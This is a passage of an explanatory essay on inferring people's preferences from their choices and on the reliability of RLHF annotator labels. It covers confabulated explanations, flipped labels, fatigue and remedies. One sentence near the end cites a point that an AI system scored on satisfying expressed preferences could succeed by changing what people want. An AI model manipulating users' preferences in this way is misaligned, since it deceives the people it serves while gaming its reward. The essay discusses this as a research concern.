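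Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. The supplier example relies on several, such as that the customer likes money, finds tables tedious and isn't trying to choose badly. Hardly anyone would dispute these, so the test is still useful even though the evidence alone doesn't establish them.

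### Looking inside the choice

Evidence can come from sources other than behaviour. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of three kings and two tens. Her hand loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

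Reading the code helps only if we know what its parts mean, and nobody can yet read a brain this way. But the customer can describe some of what went through her mind. "I opened the table, saw how long it was and closed it" is evidence about her planner, while "I trust them" is a claim about what she wants. A friend trying to tell A from B should ask what she did as well as why. Her account of what she did may not be very accurate, though, since people in the experiments on homes and films reported how they simplified the choice less accurately than what they weighed.

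### Estimating wants and limits together

A researcher who assumes how wants and limits combine can estimate both from a person's choices, though some uncertainty usually remains. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows how to describe exactly which changes to a person's reward function would not affect her behaviour under a given assumption.

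The most common assumption is that people make random mistakes. In a *Boltzmann model*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × value)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. Small mistakes are more likely than large ones. A person who makes the same mistake every time will mislead this model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. From his behaviour alone, he seems to want to smoke.

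Evans and colleagues built a model that also allows for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In one test, an imaginary diner goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. She reaches the café by a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop. A model that leaves out temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts, and it can explain the café visit only as a random mistake. The model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said she preferred the café.

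With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the true figure could easily be 50% rather than 54%. Because the diner was imaginary, the researchers could only compare the model's conclusions with people's opinions, not with a real diner's preferences. Still, the example shows that a preference can look quite different once we allow for a particular weakness.

The model doesn't include effort, but it suggests another explanation for our customer's choice. She may have wrongly believed that all the companies charged about the same. If so, her friend could learn more by telling her the prices than by doing the arithmetic for her.

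### Models with a hidden budget for thinking

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model the limit on an agent's thinking. They give the example of an agent in a maze that can walk to a blue star or an orange one. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue star when the orange one is harder to find, even though the walk to the orange star is no longer than before. A Boltzmann model can't explain this difference, because in that model choices depend on how good the options are, not on how hard it is to find that out.

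Jacob and colleagues instead give each agent an *inference budget*, the number of steps it can search before it has to act. The observer can't see the budget, so the model adds up the possibilities:

P(choice) = Σ P(budget) × P(choice, given the wants and that budget)

It then looks for the wants and the distribution of budgets that make the observed choices most likely. For our customer, the budget might be the number of tariffs she reads before she gives up. If she picks the cheapest company from a table of three but stays with her supplier when the table lists forty, a small budget explains both choices better than loyalty does.

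The researchers first tried this on five simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Their model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This was an ideal case because they had generated the moves with the same kind of model they fitted.

Since the estimated budgets were almost perfect, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of what the agents wanted. Some must have come from chance, because the agents chose partly at random. But if the researchers are even partly right, an observer can know someone's limit exactly and still be wrong about what she wants.

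With people, the advantage was much smaller. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model predicted 44.17% of human chess moves, compared with 43.77% for the best existing method. In a game where one player describes a colour and another identifies it, the model did slightly worse than the competing method when they grouped rounds by difficulty. The estimated budgets for chess do make sense, since they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time to think.

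But the researchers took it for granted that chess players want to win and that people describing a colour want their partner to pick the right one. So these experiments show that researchers can estimate how far ahead someone thinks when they already know what that person wants. The customer's friend knows neither what the customer wants nor how far ahead the customer thinks, and only the work with simulated agents tested that situation.

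A person's limits may also change while someone observes her. If the customer is poor at comparing tariffs in her first year but good at it by her third, her later choices are better evidence of what she wants. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning to choose well. They prove that some methods work for some kinds of learner, and that in other cases no method can be guaranteed to work.

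### How long a choice takes

Several recent papers consider both what a person chooses and how long they take to decide. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes. A choice between two suppliers shows only which one the customer prefers, but the speed of the choice may show how strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence for using response times this way, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the method to groups of people who want different things.

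These papers draw on the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, evidence for the two options builds up unsteadily over time, and the person chooses an option once the evidence reaches the threshold for it. The stronger her preference, the faster the evidence drifts towards the option she prefers.

A fast decision can also mean that the customer demanded less evidence. Our customer closed the table after a minute. If we assume that her threshold for evidence is the same as always, we would infer from her speed that she strongly prefers her supplier, but she may have been too tired to go on. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a fixed threshold and measures the strength of a preference by dividing the choice by the time it took.

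The table shows how this can go wrong, using results from the standard drift-diffusion model for someone who makes the same kind of choice many times. Time is in arbitrary units. The last column is her average choice divided by her average time, counting a choice as 1 if she picks the option she prefers and −1 if she doesn't.

| Person | Picks the preferred option | Average time | Apparent strength |
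|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Tired, with half the threshold | 73% | 0.23 | 2 |
| Rested, with twice the preference | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |

The tired person's preference seems to have doubled, although only her threshold has changed. But her choices have become less consistent, whereas a stronger preference would have made them more consistent. A researcher who also estimated the threshold, using both speed and consistency, could tell a changed threshold from a stronger preference. That would take many similar choices, and people don't choose an electricity supplier often enough to provide them.

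### Whether disliking effort is a preference

So far, we have treated the effort of comparing tariffs as separate from what the customer wants. One could object that she wants to avoid that effort, just as she wants to save money. In the rule V − λC, effort counts against an option as a price does, and we don't normally say that a high price stops people from acting on their real preferences.

We can't tell from her behaviour whether she wants to save £30 but plans badly when faced with a long table, or wants both money and an easy evening and plans perfectly well. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so this is the problem of planners and rewards again. Some researchers argue that many apparent biases are the best use of limited mental resources. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might in theory explain a good deal of irrational behaviour, but think the explanation would be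 extremely difficult to work out in practice.

The disagreement has fewer consequences than one might expect. Under hypothesis B, the customer's three possible outcomes compare as follows.

| What happens | If her effort counts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | £0 | £0 |
| She compares the tariffs and switches | −£10 | £30 |
| Her friend compares them and she switches | £30 | £30 |

Her friend should nag her into comparing the tariffs herself if her effort doesn't count, but not if it does. In either case, he would do her a favour by comparing them for her. She stays with her supplier because she dislikes the table of tariffs, so it would be a mistake in either case to think that she likes the supplier.

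It seems right to count the effort if she would have to make it herself. An hour of arithmetic after a long day is unpleasant, and a friend who ignored that would be ignoring something she cares about. The case is different if she has only 20 minutes before bed, because then she hasn't decided that the saving isn't worth the work. If she would happily spend an hour on it on Saturday, her friend can learn from her reluctance tonight when to bring the subject up, but not much about what she wants over the year.

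### Preferences that people construct when asked

Hypotheses A and B both assume that the customer's loyalty had a fixed value, either £35 or nothing, before anybody asked about it. Paul Slovic and other psychologists have argued that people often construct a preference only when they need one.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec ran the best-known experiments, which Schilbach (2020) describes in an economics lecture, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*. The researchers showed business students several products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they asked for the most each student would pay. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because a random draw could set the price, and they would then buy the product only if they had offered at least that much.

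The digits had nothing to do with the products but made a large difference to what students would pay. The fifth of students with the lowest numbers would pay an average of $16.09 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the highest would pay $55.64. For a box of Belgian chocolates, the averages were $9.55 and $20.64.

In a second experiment, people listened to 30 seconds of unpleasant noise. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. They then asked everyone how much payment they would really want. The 10-cent group wanted 39.8 cents on average, and the 50-cent group wanted 59.6 cents. Everyone had already heard the noise, so they learned nothing new about how bad it was from the first question. Social security numbers also affected the answers, even though they can't be a hint,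 as the payment figure might have been. The results were the same when the payments were ten times as large.

People's answers were nevertheless orderly. On average they wanted 28 cents for 10 seconds of noise, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. Ariely and his colleagues use the term *coherent arbitrariness* for this combination of not knowing what the noise was worth to them and still knowing that they should be paid more for more of it.

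This is a problem for the theory of revealed preference, because economists usually take consistent choices as a sign of a stable preference. An observer who saw only one person's prices for noise would find them sensible, and couldn't tell that a different first question would have raised or lowered them. Similarly, the friend might try to measure the customer's loyalty by asking whether she would leave for £10, then £20, and so on. He could get a clear answer of £35, and a different but equally clear one if he had started at £100.

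People do seem to have some preferences before anyone asks about them. The noise was unpleasant whatever the first question was, and people consistently wanted more money for more of it. They seem to have had a rough price range in mind, and the irrelevant number affected where in that range their answers fell. Few people have ever put a price on half a minute of noise. Schilbach thinks such effects are probably less important where people have experience, and the customer has been paying electricity bills for years.

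In his 2011 essay *The limits of introspection*, Scott Alexander argues that people infer their own preferences using the same mental processes they use to infer other people's. One of his examples is a 1965 experiment in which a researcher persuaded people to eat an insect. Those who obeyed a friendly researcher didn't claim to like it, but those who obeyed a rude one did. He suggests that the first group could tell themselves they had eaten it to please a nice person, while the second group had no such excuse and so concluded that insects weren't so bad.

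They may have been wrong about why they ate the insect but right that they now liked it, since people can come to like something by concluding that they like it. The essay's evidence, much of it from Nisbett and Wilson, is mainly about people who misidentify the causes of what they did, which doesn't show that they had no preferences beforehand. A reply in the comments on the essay goes further and denies that there are any true preferences. On this view, a person who eats dinner at six every day can say that she prefers to eat at six, but the preference only summarizes her habit and doesn't cause it.

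If that is true of the customer, there may be no fact about whether her loyalty was worth £35 to her on the evening she closed the table. There is still a fact about whether she would have switched if somebody had done the comparison for her, and her friend can get close to it by offering her the finished comparison. He should do this before he asks why she stays, because defending her choice might create the loyalty he is trying to measure.

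## Stated preferences and reasons in the training of AI systems

Developers of AI systems can't observe the choices of everyone whose preferences they want to learn, so they pay people, known as *annotators*, to choose between two responses from a language model, and then use these choices to train the model. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. One public dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, has about 160,000 pairs of responses for training. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still calls this preference-based approach the dominant technical paradigm for aligning AI with human values.

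### From comparisons to a reward model

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Her recorded choice is a *label*. A reward model learns from such labels to score responses, so that the ones people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers then train the language model to write responses that get high scores.

Most reward models assume that the probability of someone picking A is

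1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Under the Boltzmann model for two options, with β set to 1, people should pick option A about 73% of the time if it scores one point more than option B, and about 88% of the time if it scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible under this model.

Some projects also ask for a rating or a reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and could add a note explaining their choice. A standard reward model is trained only on the choice, so an invented reason does not affect it, but a resource limit can make the model worse by changing which response the annotator picks. Reasons matter when developers train on them or use them to decide which labels to trust.

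### Annotators who explained the wrong response

Wu (2026) repeated the swapped-photograph experiment with this kind of task in *Aligning to Illusions*, a single-author preprint. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for an explanation. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

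Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of the swaps they were each shown. In one case, the prompt asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant picked a response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for being "specific and accurate" in this description, which the response they had picked did not contain.

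Wu had language models sort the 200 explanations by what they drew on, and checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation drew on | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response the participant had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |
| None: the participant objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |

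More explanations drew on the response that participants had picked than on the one swapped in for it. A participant who wrote from memory would miss the swap but could still give her real reason. The 42 explanations based on the swapped-in text, about a fifth of the total, are much better evidence of confabulation.

Some participants also noticed more than they said, as in the experiments by Grassi and colleagues. Nine who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu thinks this doesn't matter for training, because an annotator who notices a wrong label and keeps quiet corrupts the data as much as one who doesn't notice. That would be true if annotation platforms swapped people's choices, but they normally have no reason to.

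The sample was small, and annotators don't usually have to write explanations or work with one response hidden. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

### Flipping labels on purpose

In a separate experiment without annotators, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, trained reward models on it, and measured their *reward margin*, which is how far, on average, a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one in pairs it hasn't seen. Reversing about 16% of the labels at random halved the margin for a small reward model, and reversing about 33% halved it for a larger one.

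Reward models are usually measured by the share of pairs they rank correctly, which changed much less. For the smaller model, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were. A developer who looked only at this measure could easily miss the wrong labels.

But a smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose 88% of people prefer response A to response B, so the reward model should score A two points higher. If 16% of the labels are then reversed at random, only 76% of them favour A, and the best-fitting difference falls to about 1.15 points. The difference should shrink when the labels are less reliable, and the reward model still scores A higher.

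Wu therefore also tested how well the reward models could choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The benefit shrank as the share of wrong labels grew and necessarily disappeared at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Wu also judged the choices using the reward model trained on the original labels, and this favours models trained on similar labels.

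Errors in close pairs did more damage. Reversing the 30% of labels where the reward model scored the two responses most similarly nearly destroyed the signal, while Wu found that reversing the 30% where the scores differed most left it largely intact. This is worrying because annotators presumably make the most mistakes on close pairs. But Wu reversed *every* label in the close group, whereas annotators who couldn't tell the responses apart and guessed would get about half of them right. Real errors would be as harmful as Wu's only if annotators consistently picked the worse response, for instance because it was usually longer and they all favoured length when in doubt. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method in which the chance of a wrong label can vary from pair to pair.

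### Whether the labels themselves are unreliable

Wu found that people miss 91% of swaps, which casts more direct doubt on the explanations annotators give after choosing than on their labels. The participants made their choices before the swap, so a person could pick the better response for a good reason and then fail to notice that the next page showed the other one. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for labels, and combining it with Wu's other result, that wrong labels in a sixth of pairs can halve the reward margin, does not show that RLHF is in serious trouble.

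The evidence about the labels is better. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels 56.1% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators 63% of the time. If one response in each pair really were better, and everyone made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each person picked the worse response about a quarter of the time. But people may disagree because they want different things from an AI system.

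Asking the same person twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had first called it only "slightly better". In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average when they saw the pair again. The figures aren't directly comparable, but people may find it easier to judge consistently how similar two texts are than which one they prefer.

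Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't express any preference. They examined two existing datasets in which people rated responses or prompts from 0 to 100. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. When the same person rated nearly identical items in that dataset, the ratings differed by 15 points or more about a fifth of the time.

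In the second dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Less consistent annotators gave lower ratings, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors don't cancel out. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators would tend to keep those who rate nearly everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

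### Where annotators' limits could enter

Suppose an annotator, late in her shift, compares two long answers about tax. One is a tidy list and the other is three dense paragraphs. Checking either would mean looking up the rules, so she skips that, picks the list and writes that it is "more accurate". She might have picked the paragraphs if somebody had told her that the list gave the wrong deadline. If many annotators do the same, their mistakes won't cancel out, and the reward model will learn to favour tidy lists.

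Annotators leave some of the text unread. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of responses on a screen that blurred the text until they moved the mouse over it. They tended to skip words near the ends of responses. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the responses they rejected and 16 in the ones they chose.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators often recognise a poor response early and stop reading. That would be a sensible way to save effort, but annotators might also reject a response because they stopped before the useful part. Annotators who disagreed on a pair of responses had read roughly as much of it as those who agreed, which the researchers take as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily make labels worse. But agreement is weak evidence of this, because annotators who all skip the last paragraph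 can all miss the same mistake in it. Annotators also had to uncover the text with a mouse, which is slower than ordinary reading and may have led them to skip more than usual.

After each choice, participants chose a reason from "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other". Participants who hadn't finished reading the other response had no option for saying so except "Other". "More Concise" is especially hard to interpret, because participants who chose it may have thought users want shorter answers, or may have wanted less to read themselves.

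Evidence of fatigue is weaker. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, and interpreted this as a sign that they had stopped deliberating. But the study had only three annotators, the trend was clear for only two, and the task was to label the emotional tone of texts rather than to choose between responses.

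*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Its annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, each story about 500 words long, and rated them on six qualities. The fastest annotator typically took 108 seconds per pair, or more than 500 words a minute. Leaving out one very fast annotator, a professional reader, changed the overall results by no more than 1.9 percentage points. This shows that one hurried annotator needn't distort an average, but it doesn't show what happens when most annotators hurry.

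Stress could also affect labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work may shift annotators' preferences over time. If it shifted everyone's preferences in the same direction, collecting more labels wouldn't remove the bias. They present this as a possibility to check for, not a finding.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against low effort as an explanation for the inconsistent ratings they found, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and depends on the wording and content of the prompt. But attention checks mainly catch people who aren't reading at all. A tired annotator who reads quickly could pass one and still judge a prompt by its most alarming word, so her ratings would also depend on wording. This evidence therefore doesn't distinguish people who have no preference from people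 who didn't make the effort to form one.

We also can't infer what annotators did from a reward model's faults. Wu found that the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed at random. A reward model may therefore favour long answers more than the annotators did, because random mistakes in the labels made a mild tendency stronger.

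None of these studies randomly varied how much work a comparison took. Researchers could give some annotators the two tax answers alone, and others the same answers with the relevant rules. If the second group chose differently, the work of checking would have affected the first group's labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models comparisons by people with limited attention, but a model can't show how often the work of checking affects labels in practice.

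### What the proposed remedies can do

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not help much. In Wu's experiment, annotators who didn't notice that their choice had been swapped wrote explanations about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write them, so a developer couldn't use length or writing time to spot them. De Langis and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that annotators who gave the same reason were more likely to agree on the label, though the result was close to the usual threshold. A written reason is most useful when it makes a claim that someone can check, such as "B gives the wrong deadline", rather than a general judgment such as "A is more helpful". A developer can check the deadline whatever made the annotator pick A.

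Wu recommends that annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose. This would prevent them from picking a criterion to fit a choice they had already made, although they could still apply it carelessly. Wu didn't test the idea. Annotators may also interpret the same criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and both may be consistent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

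Developers could also train annotators or reword the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested both as ways to get people to choose as the learning algorithm assumes they do. According to Wu, this work shows that simple changes in wording or display can shift people's preferences. Such changes could make labels easier to learn from without bringing them closer to what people want.

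Repeating some comparisons reveals which labels are unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that slight preferences often changed, so it tested AI models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". But repetition can't reveal a shortcut that annotators take every time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in AI responses, randomly split its human data into halves, which gave almost the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. This shows that the result is reproducible, but the halves would agree just as well if all the annotators favoured the answer that was easier to read.

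Response times could show how strong a preference is, but most of the support for using them comes from theory and simulation. With simulated times, *ResponseRank* matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data. Its experiments with language models used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, as the sign of a strong preference. The mouse-tracking study gives modest support from real readers, since people who disagreed about a pair took about 7% longer on each word than people who agreed. *ResponseRank* compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices or one session. This would account for an annotator who is always quick, but not for one who speeds up as she tires during a session.

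Help with checking would remove some of the annotators' work without asking them to report on it, as the friend does for the customer. An assistant could mark the deadline in each tax answer and show the official one beside it. But if it marked only the mistakes it could find, it might also steer the annotators' choices. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the ends of responses, which would encourage annotators to read that far but add to their work.

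Bridgers, in a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests supplementing individual preference judgements with AI assistance, expert judgement and deliberation among people from different backgrounds. Wu also recommends deliberation. It could help a group notice a mistake that each member would have missed alone. But it takes far more effort per pair, so it would suit a few difficult questions better than 160,000 routine ones. Neither Bridgers nor Wu tested whether deliberation produces better labels.

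### Whether preferences are the right target

All these remedies assume that developers should measure preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that they shouldn't, even if they could do it perfectly. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and a single score loses most of that content. Someone may value both honesty and kindness without a fixed rate for trading one against the other. Her preferences also change over time and between situations, so it isn't clear which ones an AI system should satisfy. And a theory on which AI systems should satisfy preferences doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

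They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate these standards. For the tax question, one standard might be that an assistant must not state a deadline without checking it. The tidy list would then be a bad answer even if every annotator preferred it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged by how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences could succeed by changing what they want. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that no system may violate, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people really have. A theorem from 1947 shows that a single score can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain axioms, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also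 prefers A to C. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that the preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of these axioms. A score might still predict most choices fairly well, so this is a reason to use reward models cautiously rather than to abandon them.

Bridgers makes an argument that can serve as a reply, though it wasn't written as one. A value is a human value only if people hold it, so developers will always need some human input to confirm that a system's behaviour fits human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, since they want people to negotiate the standards. But these people could also be tired, or settle for a rule because it is easy to state.

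The proposal still has an advantage, because people could agree on a standard once, with time to think, instead of expressing it through thousands of quick choices. Applying the standard in advance is harder, because a person, or a system that people have reason to trust, still has to check facts such as the tax deadline.
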